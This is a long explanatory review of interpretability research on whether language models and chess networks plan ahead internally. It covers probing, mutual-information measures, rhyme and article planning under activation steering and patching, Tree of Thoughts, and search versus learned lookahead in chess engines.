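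The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because some things are easy to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a number X has ten equally likely values. A probe that uses X to predict a quantity that is always 0 makes no errors, although X contains no information about that quantity. If the quantity instead equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise, the probe makes many errors, although X now contains about 1.66 bits of information about it. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) Researchers therefore need to compare the probe with a predictor that doesn't use the model's activations, such as one that always guesses the most common answer.

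A probe may also compute the result it is meant to detect. If the activations encode only the numbers 17 and 24, a powerful enough probe could learn to multiply them and output 408, even if the model never calculated it. Linear probes reduce this risk, but they can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

Even a carefully checked probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Only an intervention can test this. When a model reads "Preheat the oven", its activations probably identify the text as a recipe. A probe could use this to predict that the word "minutes" will appear soon, even though the model hasn't planned to write it.

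### Later words in a single hidden state

In *Future Lens*, an early study of this kind, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether its activations at "in" already contain "York" as well as "New".

The researchers trained linear probes, but got better results by copying the activations from "in" into the same layer of the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, such as a request for more information. If the model then continued with "New York City", the copied activations must have carried that information. The most successful version used an artificial prompt trained to bring the information out. It recovered the token after next with more than 48% accuracy at best, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together.

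The test supplies the tokens in between, so the model receives "New" before it has to produce "York", which often follows "New" anyway. The gain of about 28 percentage points over the baseline is therefore a better measure of what the activations add than the 48% figure.

Much of this information may reflect how predictable the text is. When GPT-J was less than 30% confident about its next token, the method recovered the token after that 26% of the time, compared with 95% when GPT-J was more than 90% confident. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they looked at most four tokens ahead.

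### Why a model would hold this information

A model might compute something early because the result will be useful later, or because it is useful immediately and happens to remain useful. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls the first explanation pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. If a model works out that a story's narrator is a doctor, that information may help it predict both the next word and a word in the next paragraph, so it is a breadcrumb. If the model starts a calculation while writing an unrelated word because it will need the result later, it is pre-caching.

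Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching. When a model predicts a later token badly, training also adjusts the earlier computations that the prediction drew on through attention. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, so each position learned only to predict its own next token. If a myopically trained model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must have been valuable.

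To check that the method could detect pre-caching, they made up a task that rewards it. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number x_n. Usually it only has to repeat that number, but with probability p it has to give this sum instead:

sin(10x_(n−1)) + sin(10x_(n−2)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))

The network has no use for the sine of a number at the position where the number appears, but computing it there saves work later, because the network would otherwise have to calculate ten sines at once.

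When the model needed the sum 30% of the time (p = 0.3), the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering 0. The ordinary model pre-cached even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time, with an error of 0.096 against the myopic model's 1.10. Linear probes could read sin(10x_n), where x_n is the current number, after the first layer. The probes couldn't have calculated it themselves, because x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear relationship.

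On ordinary text, myopic training did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The harm grew with model size and was no longer negligible for Pythia 2.8B. Larger models may therefore prepare more for later text, but 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the trend may not continue.

Information about the future can also arise in a third way. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training develops a feature because it helps at one position, the network may also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They studied it in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from such a network, including squares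 that don't affect which moves are legal next.

The researchers repeated the network's training and measured how much each kind of training signal contributed to its representation of each square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, circuit sharing contributed between 2.9 and 9.9 on their scale (a 95% confidence interval), while the signal from later moves contributed between 0.6 and 3.1. Both helped, but circuit sharing probably helped more. So when a probe finds information a model doesn't yet need, the model may not have computed it to prepare for later.

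### Probing a chain of thought

Researchers have also tried to predict properties of a whole response from its beginning. According to *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) predicted the number of reasoning steps and other key attributes from early hidden states. Xu, Yu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the star-graph experiment, tested how widely such findings hold, using a probing method called Tele-Lens on 12 tasks.

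Tele-Lens takes the activations at one token in a chain of thought and passes them through a small trained network. For predictions of words or answers, the result then goes through the model's own output layer, which converts it into probabilities for tokens. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer to predict three things:

- each of the next eight tokens;
- the total length of the reasoning;
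- the final answer, chosen from a fixed set of 20 tokens.

The researchers applied the probes to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same 12 tasks by rewarding correct answers. The smaller model's reasoning was more regular and much shorter, averaging about 1,300 characters compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on how much planning to expect.

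Three of the tasks need an explicit procedure: checking whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times (Parity), deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected (Cycle), and finding the largest sum of numbers in a list when no two chosen numbers may be neighbours (Subsum). Five involve mathematics or logic puzzles, and four mainly test knowledge and reading.

Parity gives the clearest result. To decide whether 7 appears an odd number of times in 7177, a model can count 1, 1, 2, 3 and answer "odd". The count is even after three digits, so the final digit changes the answer. The table shows the probability the probe gave to the final answer after the model counted each of the last three digits, where guessing would give 0.5.

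| Model | Two digits left | One digit left | No digits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The whole sequence was in the prompt, so a model could in principle have worked out the answer earlier, but the probe did not detect it even with one digit left. On Cycle, the probe likewise detected the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. In mathematics and logic, the answer also tended to become detectable close to the end.

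Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon, meaning that their activations mostly support the next local step and don't contain a precise plan for the whole solution. But the final-answer probe tests whether a model has already found the result, not whether it has a plan to find it. A person who decides to count the sevens from left to right has a plan for the whole task but doesn't know the answer until the end.

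The other predictions partly address this objection. The smaller model's activations usually contained some information about the next two tokens, with the correct token among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. It fell more slowly on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, so the model may represent a routine it is going to follow. Accuracy was much lower on all tasks for Qwen3-32B.

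Early activations also predicted reasoning length poorly on most tasks. The smaller model's Parity and Subsum results were exceptions, but longer lists of digits take longer to process, so the probe could have estimated reasoning length from prompt length. On Cycle, reasoning length depends on the path between the two nodes, and the predictions were unreliable. The same shortcut could affect other studies that predict the number of steps in a response, so those studies need a baseline that uses only the prompt.

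### Where answers appear early

On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes often found signs of the final answer in the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe this as a rough impression based on familiar patterns rather than a solution already worked out. As evidence, they report that on almost all tasks, the probes' early answers were less accurate than those Qwen3-32B gave when it had to answer immediately.

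This comparison doesn't fully support their explanation. Qwen3-32B got 78.8% of questions right on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when it answered immediately, and 91.4% with written reasoning, so it can reach many answers using only its hidden activations. The early probe may have done worse because it couldn't detect all the relevant information in those activations, or because a model about to write out its reasoning doesn't need to select an answer yet. Neither possibility explains how the model reaches the answers it gives immediately.

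The early signals can still save a model a little work. The researchers let each model write five tokens, then skipped the rest of its reasoning if the probe was confident about the answer. At one confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions. Across all 12 tasks, it skipped reasoning on only 2.8% of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. This suggests that the probe can identify some questions that don't need written reasoning.

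Xu, Yu and colleagues used open models because they needed access to the weights. Outside researchers can't run the same test on a model available only as an online service, so these results don't show how early GPT-6 Astra computes its answers.

### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how closely a model's activations before it starts an answer are related to its activations at each later token. They did this to avoid using a probe, which might learn the task itself.

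The activations before the answer can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the researchers first compressed them. They trained a network to replace each set of activations with one of 256 codes and to reconstruct the activations from that code as closely as possible. A second, similar network assigned one of 64 codes to the final-layer activations of each later token. Neither network learned to predict the later activations from the earlier ones, or the reverse.

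The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log2 [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts in which codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are their overall shares. Suppose there are only two codes at each point, and they occur in 100 texts as follows:

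| | Later code C | Later code D |
|---|---|---|
| Early code A | 40 | 10 |
| Early code B | 10 | 40 |

Each code occurs in half of the texts, so the mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

The mutual information would be 1 bit if A always occurred with C and B with D, and 0 if all four pairs were equally common. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so their figures show how the relationship changes with distance but not how much a model plans in absolute terms.

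They trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-3 on two artificial tasks. In one, the models completed sequences that followed an invented grammar. Mutual information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline.

In the other task, the models had to write out a path between two nodes in a graph. Two paths were correct, unlike in a star graph. On paths of four nodes, the activations before the answer had higher mutual information with the step that produced the second intermediate node than with the step that produced the first. The researchers suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the goal. On paths of six nodes, mutual information stayed fairly high throughout the path, rather than declining steadily as it did for the grammar.

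The same method can test whether a model keeps track of alternatives. For graphs that the models solved, the researchers measured how much information the activations contained about the correct path the model didn't write, then divided it by the amount about a decoy, an equally long path that didn't reach the goal. A ratio above 1 means the activations contained more information about the unused correct path.

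| Training | Ratio, four nodes | Accuracy | Ratio, six nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore represented something about both solutions before writing either, but this doesn't show that they compared the two. A network that traced every connection back from the goal would find both correct paths and exclude the decoy without comparing the correct paths to each other.

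The model trained on next tokens may have reached 60% accuracy without looking all the way to the goal. In the six-node graphs, two of the three long paths from the start led to the goal, so a model that picked one of the three at random and followed it to the end would be right about two-thirds of the time. Short side branches in the graphs could lower that figure. The 85% result is stronger evidence of lookahead.

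Mutual information is also imperfect evidence of planning because later tokens can share information with the prompt simply by attending to it. If a prompt mentions a rare name and the model copies it 20 tokens later, the activations at both points will share information even if the model never planned to use the name. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning and rely on comparisons within each task.

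They used ordinary web text to study the separate question of which earlier parts of a text are most informative about the next token. They divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens and found that the most recent block and the last layers shared the most information with the model's prediction, though older blocks still contributed. This measures how far back a model draws on its earlier computation, so it doesn't show how far ahead the model plans in ordinary language.

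Even with these limitations, the results are evidence against a single planning horizon for all language models. Networks of the same design showed a rapid decline on grammar and a longer reach on path-finding. Each of these networks was trained on only one task, but Tele-Lens found similar variation within a single model. Qwen3-32B showed early signs of its answers to knowledge questions but none on Parity. A horizon measured on one task therefore does not reliably predict the same model's horizon on another.

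### When a probe finds nothing

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained probes on the grammar task, using the larger model. The probes predicted the next token well above chance, but their accuracy for later tokens was low and barely changed with distance. In the same model, by contrast, the mutual information between the compressed codes fell rapidly with distance, so the probes may have missed some information about later tokens.

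Pal and colleagues similarly found that their results with GPT-J depended on how they read the model's activations. For text ending in an ordinary lower-case word, they copied activations from the same middle layer into either a fixed prompt or a trained one. The fixed prompt recovered the token after next 19.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the trained prompt.

Compressing the activations can also remove evidence of a detailed plan. With 256 codes, the summary of everything before the answer can carry at most 8 bits, and on the four-node path task the reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. Low mutual information, like a failed probe, is therefore only weak evidence that a model hasn't planned.

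## Changing a planned word inside the model

Researchers test whether a future word that a probe detects is part of a plan by changing the word's representation and checking whether the model writes something different. Hanna and Ameisen require evidence of both forward planning, in which the representation causes the model to write the planned word at least two tokens later, and backward planning, in which it also causes the model to write the words that lead up to it.

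In the "an accountant" example from the first section, removing an early representation of "accountant" should make the model switch to "a", because most nouns take "a". If it still writes "an", something else determined the article.

The same researchers show how a successful probe can fail this test. They gave several models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for another sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could often identify which of four common animals the model would choose. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually their choice didn't change. The sentences also didn't prepare for a particular animal, since words like "small" and "curious" fit many animals.

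### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started this line of work with the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's multi-layer perceptrons using 30 million features. Only a few features are active on any given text, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". They could then turn individual features up or down in the original model.

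Features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break. The researchers turned down both features and turned up a "green" feature they had found in another poem. This made "green" a likely last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. With those features turned down, the model worded the line differently and ended it with "habit". Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit".

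Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Some lines fitted the new word well. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But it continued a poem about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up "green". The 70% figure counts only last words, so the share of lines that fit the injected word throughout is probably lower.

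Injecting a word shows that the model can write towards it, but not that it normally does so. Turning down the "rabbit" feature is better evidence of normal behaviour, because the model had activated that feature itself. Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as successes of a method that gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it and have turned to open models.

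### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a simpler kind of transcoder for each layer. They chose tasks in which a short word has to agree with a longer one that follows it:

| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| is or are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
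| el or la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

On the first task, the two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better on nouns that need "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

The researchers then looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. When a model had correctly written "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. When the noun takes "a", zeroing or multiplying the noun's features had little effect on the article, probably because a model can write "a" by default without knowing the noun.

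One objection to this experiment is that the "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, without any planning, because "an" often comes just before "accountant". To check this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. This weakened the effect considerably, which suggests that the planned noun works mainly through other features that select the article. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this explanation is less plausible for "is 1".

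The verb task shows most clearly what the smaller models lack. They could work out that one dog was left, but they didn't do so in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always correctly chose "is".

The Spanish results were weaker. No model got more than 60% of the feminine nouns right. The researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with common ones, rather than acquiring one general planning mechanism.

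### Why Qwen-3 seldom plans far ahead in couplets

For a longer-range test, Hanna and Ameisen had the five models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if only the vowels had to match.

The model mostly rhymed without planning the line around the rhyme. The end of the first line activated features for the rhyming sound, but these had little effect on how the model began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieved the sound from there and chose a word to match. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too early.

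The researchers next replaced the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with one from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The sound therefore influenced a word many tokens later, which meets the requirement for forward planning.

To test backward planning, they took the second lines that the models had written with and without this change and removed the last word from each. If the altered lines led up to the new rhyme, a model steered towards that rhyme should have produced it more often after them than after the unaltered lines. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. Without steering, the models completed even the altered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The words in the middle had changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme much better than the old one.

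In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did prepare for a specific word. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during an ordinary story, the model sometimes adapted the preceding phrase as well, and larger models did so more often. This kind of planning covers a short phrase but not a whole line.

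Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning further ahead is hard to learn. A model has to represent the goal and learn how to lead up to it in many different contexts, so training may make easier improvements first. Teacher forcing may also reduce the benefit of planning, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given it before it has to predict "accountant". They expect that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output would benefit more from planning, because it has to continue from its own mistakes.

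### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that didn't need a transcoder, so they could apply it to many models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. For most sizes, they included both the base model and the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions.

Their method is called activation steering. To change a rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they recorded a model's activations at the end of 85 first lines with each rhyme and calculated:

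steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

They then added this vector to the model's activations at one token and one layer while it read a new line ending in "-ick". To measure forward planning, they generated 1,000 couplets for each of 20 rhyme pairs and counted how many ended with the new rhyme. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the original one without steering.

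The researchers measured backward planning by having models regenerate the last word of a line. Given "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers then removed the first line and the word "trick" and had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". Only the remaining words of the second line could now point towards "-ick". All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering towards "-ain" changed the line about the house to "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". In lines written under steering, the models restored the new rhyme about as often as the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

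The researchers also steered answers to questions, for example from "an elephant" to "a whale". This changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" and "an" before the noun. However, when a question strongly suggested one animal, the new noun appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions where it was the expected answer.

Researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many of 7 keys were left after 4 were lost. Steering the model from the correct answer, 3, towards 1 made it write the singular verb "is" 93% of the time and answer "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", so steering must have changed more than the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "is" only about 9% of the time.

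### Information at the line break

Where steering works differs between models. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model they tested by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break, the position used in Claude 3.5 Haiku, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

*Where's the Plan?* examines this difference in 14 models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It uses activation patching, which copies the activations at one token from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, one prompt begins with the line "She wandered home alone into the dark", and the other begins with the same line but with "night" in place of "dark". If the researchers copy the activations at "night" into the run on the "dark" prompt, and the model then ends the couplet with "light", those activations must have influenced the rhyme.

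The table shows how often four of the models switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, the rate at the line break was between 0% and 7%. Probes could still decode rhyme information there in many of the models, more easily in the larger ones.

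Gemma-3-27B was the exception. When the researchers changed one layer at a time, changes at the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so at around layer 30 of 62. Changes at the line break then began to affect it, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, carried out most of the transfer from the last word to the line break. Replacing only the information these five heads transferred changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

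These patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the peak rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The exception is better supported than the exact rates, because a check with steering vectors and much more data showed the same pattern, as did Maar and colleagues' experiments.

In very small models, the position where the change works can be later still. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on verses that lacked only the final word. One verse ended "And found a hidden passage", and the natural rhyme was a word such as "out". Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when the injection was at the last token of the prompt and stayed near zero otherwise. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same change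 at the line break has no effect in these models.

Jacopin calls this an early commitment, but it is early only in the sequence of layers. The rhyming word comes immediately after the token where the change works, so a plan has no words in between to shape, and this isn't planning by Hanna and Ameisen's criteria.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested. Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets, and *Where's the Plan?* finds only one model that relies on the line break. The measurements agree more than the conclusions do. In both studies that compared the two positions, intervening at the last word usually changed the rhyme, and intervening at the line break changed it in Gemma 3 27B. The only other model in which Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break, Gemma 2 9B, wasn't among the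 14 models in *Where's the Plan?*.

The main difficulty is that replacing the activations at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme whether or not the model plans. Swapping the activations for "dark" with those for "night" in an early layer has almost the same effect as editing the prompt, so a model that considered the rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch to the new one. The switch is therefore evidence of planning only if the words leading up to the rhyme also prepare for it. *Where's the Plan?* counts only the final rhymes, so it can't distinguish planning from improvisation.

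The two studies that examine the words in between used different tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the second line's words could point the model towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both. Because these already pushed the model towards a rhyme, they could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between, and the test may have missed some backward planning.

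However, a line can pass Maar and colleagues' test because of its last few words. "Enduring sun and" leads naturally to "rain", whatever the model was preparing when it wrote "And stood for years". Their analysis of Gemma 2 9B also points to late preparation. Two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets, and these heads usually made a difference only towards the end of the line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that models sometimes prepare a short phrase. Most likely, many open models lead up to a rhyme over a few tokens, and few plan a whole line around it.

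The studies also differ in what they count as the planned item. Maar and colleagues mostly steered between rhyme families, such as all the words that rhyme with "night". When they tried to steer a model from "light" to "night", or the reverse, the probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. A plan to end a line in "-ight" is much less specific than a plan to end it with "night". Lindsey and colleagues found features for specific words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the Haiku result isn't directly comparable with most of the results for open models.

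A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Gemma 3 27B still planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to either the first line's last word or the line break while it wrote the second line, but not when they blocked both. When a model has the same information in two places, changing one may have no effect because the model can use the other. The near-zero rates in *Where's the Plan?* are good evidence that those models don't depend on the line break, but not that they never plan.

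Model size probably explains some of the remaining differences. Studies that compared sizes generally found stronger signs of planning in larger models, although the Llama-3.1-70B results show that size alone doesn't make the line break important. None of the experiments covers a model from late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the largest open model tested has 70 billion parameters.

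### One planned word and several decisions

Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares "rabbit" six tokens in advance. This involves about two latent steps, and the tokens in between don't add more, because the model chooses "like", "a" and "starving" in separate forward passes. Each pass can use both the planned word and the text written so far. The experiments don't show that the model had already chosen "starving" by the line break.

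Both "rabbit" and "habit" were available to the model at the line break, but the researchers didn't test whether the model had predicted the line each word would lead to and compared the two lines.

In a chain of planned decisions, one planned choice would depend on another. Suppose a model writing a four-line verse chooses the last word of line two because of the word it plans to use at the end of line four. Changing the representation of the line-four word should then change the last word of line two and the words that lead up to it. The rhyme and article experiments each change a single planned item, so they don't test for this kind of dependency.

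## How tree search differs from lookahead learned by a network

The rhyme experiments did not settle whether a model compares the different rhyme words it could aim for. A tree search compares options at every step by working out where each would lead. Chess networks and language models often make better decisions when researchers add a search program to them. This improvement is the main reason for treating search and implicit planning as separate capabilities.

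### The parts of a search

In the puzzle Game24, a player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 1, 3, 5 and 12, one answer is 12 × (5 − 3) × 1. A language model that writes its solution straight through might start with 12 + 5 = 17, which leaves 1, 3 and 17. No combination of these makes 24, so the model can't succeed unless it goes back.

Tree of Thoughts (2023) keeps several partial solutions open at once. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the method as dividing the work between a search program and a language model. The program prompts the model to suggest next steps, called thoughts, and usually also to rate the partial solutions. It then selects which partial solution to extend, and can return to an earlier one. The program stores the tree, and the model keeps no record between calls.

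A search of this kind needs four things:

- a candidate generator, which suggests steps such as 12 + 5 or 5 − 3;
- a model of consequences, which works out the numbers that remain after each step;
- an evaluator, which estimates whether 24 is still within reach;
- a budget, which limits how many partial solutions the program can examine, and a rule for spending it.

Sharon divides the work slightly differently, with a separate part that tests whether a solution is finished. The consequences of each step are implicit because the steps so far determine which numbers remain.

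A learned policy is a network trained to choose a move directly from the current situation. An ordinary network uses the same amount of computation for every choice, and any lookahead it does is built into its weights, so giving it more time makes no difference. A tree search can choose better moves when given more computation, even with the same weights, and a programmer can replace its evaluator without changing the other parts.

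### Strong chess without search

Stockfish, a leading chess engine, examines many continuations before it chooses a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could imitate Stockfish's judgements without searching. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess, which gave them 15.3 billion examples.

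Their largest transformer has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It predicts Stockfish's evaluation of one move at a time, and a program plays the move with the highest predicted evaluation. This procedure does not simulate the opponent's reply.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Memorisation can't explain its strength, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

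On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91% of the game points. In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, so it should take about 9% of the game points against it. The tournament also included the engines AlphaZero, from DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, which is open-source, each with and without search.

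| System | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| The transformer, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

The first two rows are the better comparison because each engine uses the same trained networks with and without search. A policy network suggests moves and a value network predicts who will win. With search, the engine runs 400 simulations using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves that the policy network favours or that have worked well so far. When the simulation reaches a new position, the value network rates that position, and the engine uses the rating to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the engine plays the move it tried most often.

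The table's ratings without search come from the policy networks. Using only the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move gives ratings of 1992 for AlphaZero and 2418 for Leela. Search therefore adds at least 440 points to the rating of either the policy or the value network alone.

Playing without search also has a weakness in won positions. The transformer may give the same top score to a move that leads to checkmate in three moves and one that leads to checkmate in five. It has no record of its earlier choices, so it can switch between plans and never finish the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move when all of the top five moves had a predicted winning chance above 99%. The transformer's ratings therefore include a little help from search, though only in positions that were already almost certainly won.

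### Search by a program and search in text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a model, external and internal. Both are explicit search, because "internal" here means that the model writes the search out as text.

Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on written records of board games. Given a position and a move, it can write the resulting position. It can also list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. On randomly generated chess boards unlike those in its training data, it wrote the correct new position 99.6% of the time. The outside program therefore only has to manage the search tree and decide how much to search.

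Without search, the model had an estimated chess rating of 2923. The rating rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. The first 500 simulations added 208 points and the next 1,500 added only 78. The ratings with search are approximate because search would make the model too slow for the time limits the rating scale assumes.

For the written version, the researchers trained the model further on minimax trees set out as text. It could then write a tree, pass the values back to the first move and choose a move, all in one response. On about 6,000 positions, 99.6% of its trees had the shape specified in the prompt. Its playing strength increased with the length of the search. In one position, the model first preferred a move that didn't win, then found the only winning move after writing out its three best candidates one step further.

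Written search shows that a network can learn the search procedure itself as well as the moves that a search would recommend. The researchers stopped the written-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, so the ratings don't show which version is stronger. In both versions, the model plays better with a larger search budget, and people can see which alternatives it considered.

### Lookahead in a single forward pass

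A network that plays without explicit search may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) investigates whether this happens in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares is a token, so researchers can look for information about a move at the square where the piece will land.

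In one of the study's chess puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network is given only the starting position and has to choose the knight move. If it does so because of the checkmate, its activations at h4 should affect its choice even though no piece has moved there yet.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They copied the activations at one square from a run on a slightly changed board, where a different move was best, into the original run. In layer 10, copying the square of the player's second move (the third move, counting both sides) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the one the researchers had changed, would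 lower it only to about 37%.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

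These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a later move to choose the current one. They come from puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and found effects from the fifth move and weaker signs of the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move. It also studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles and found that disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other.

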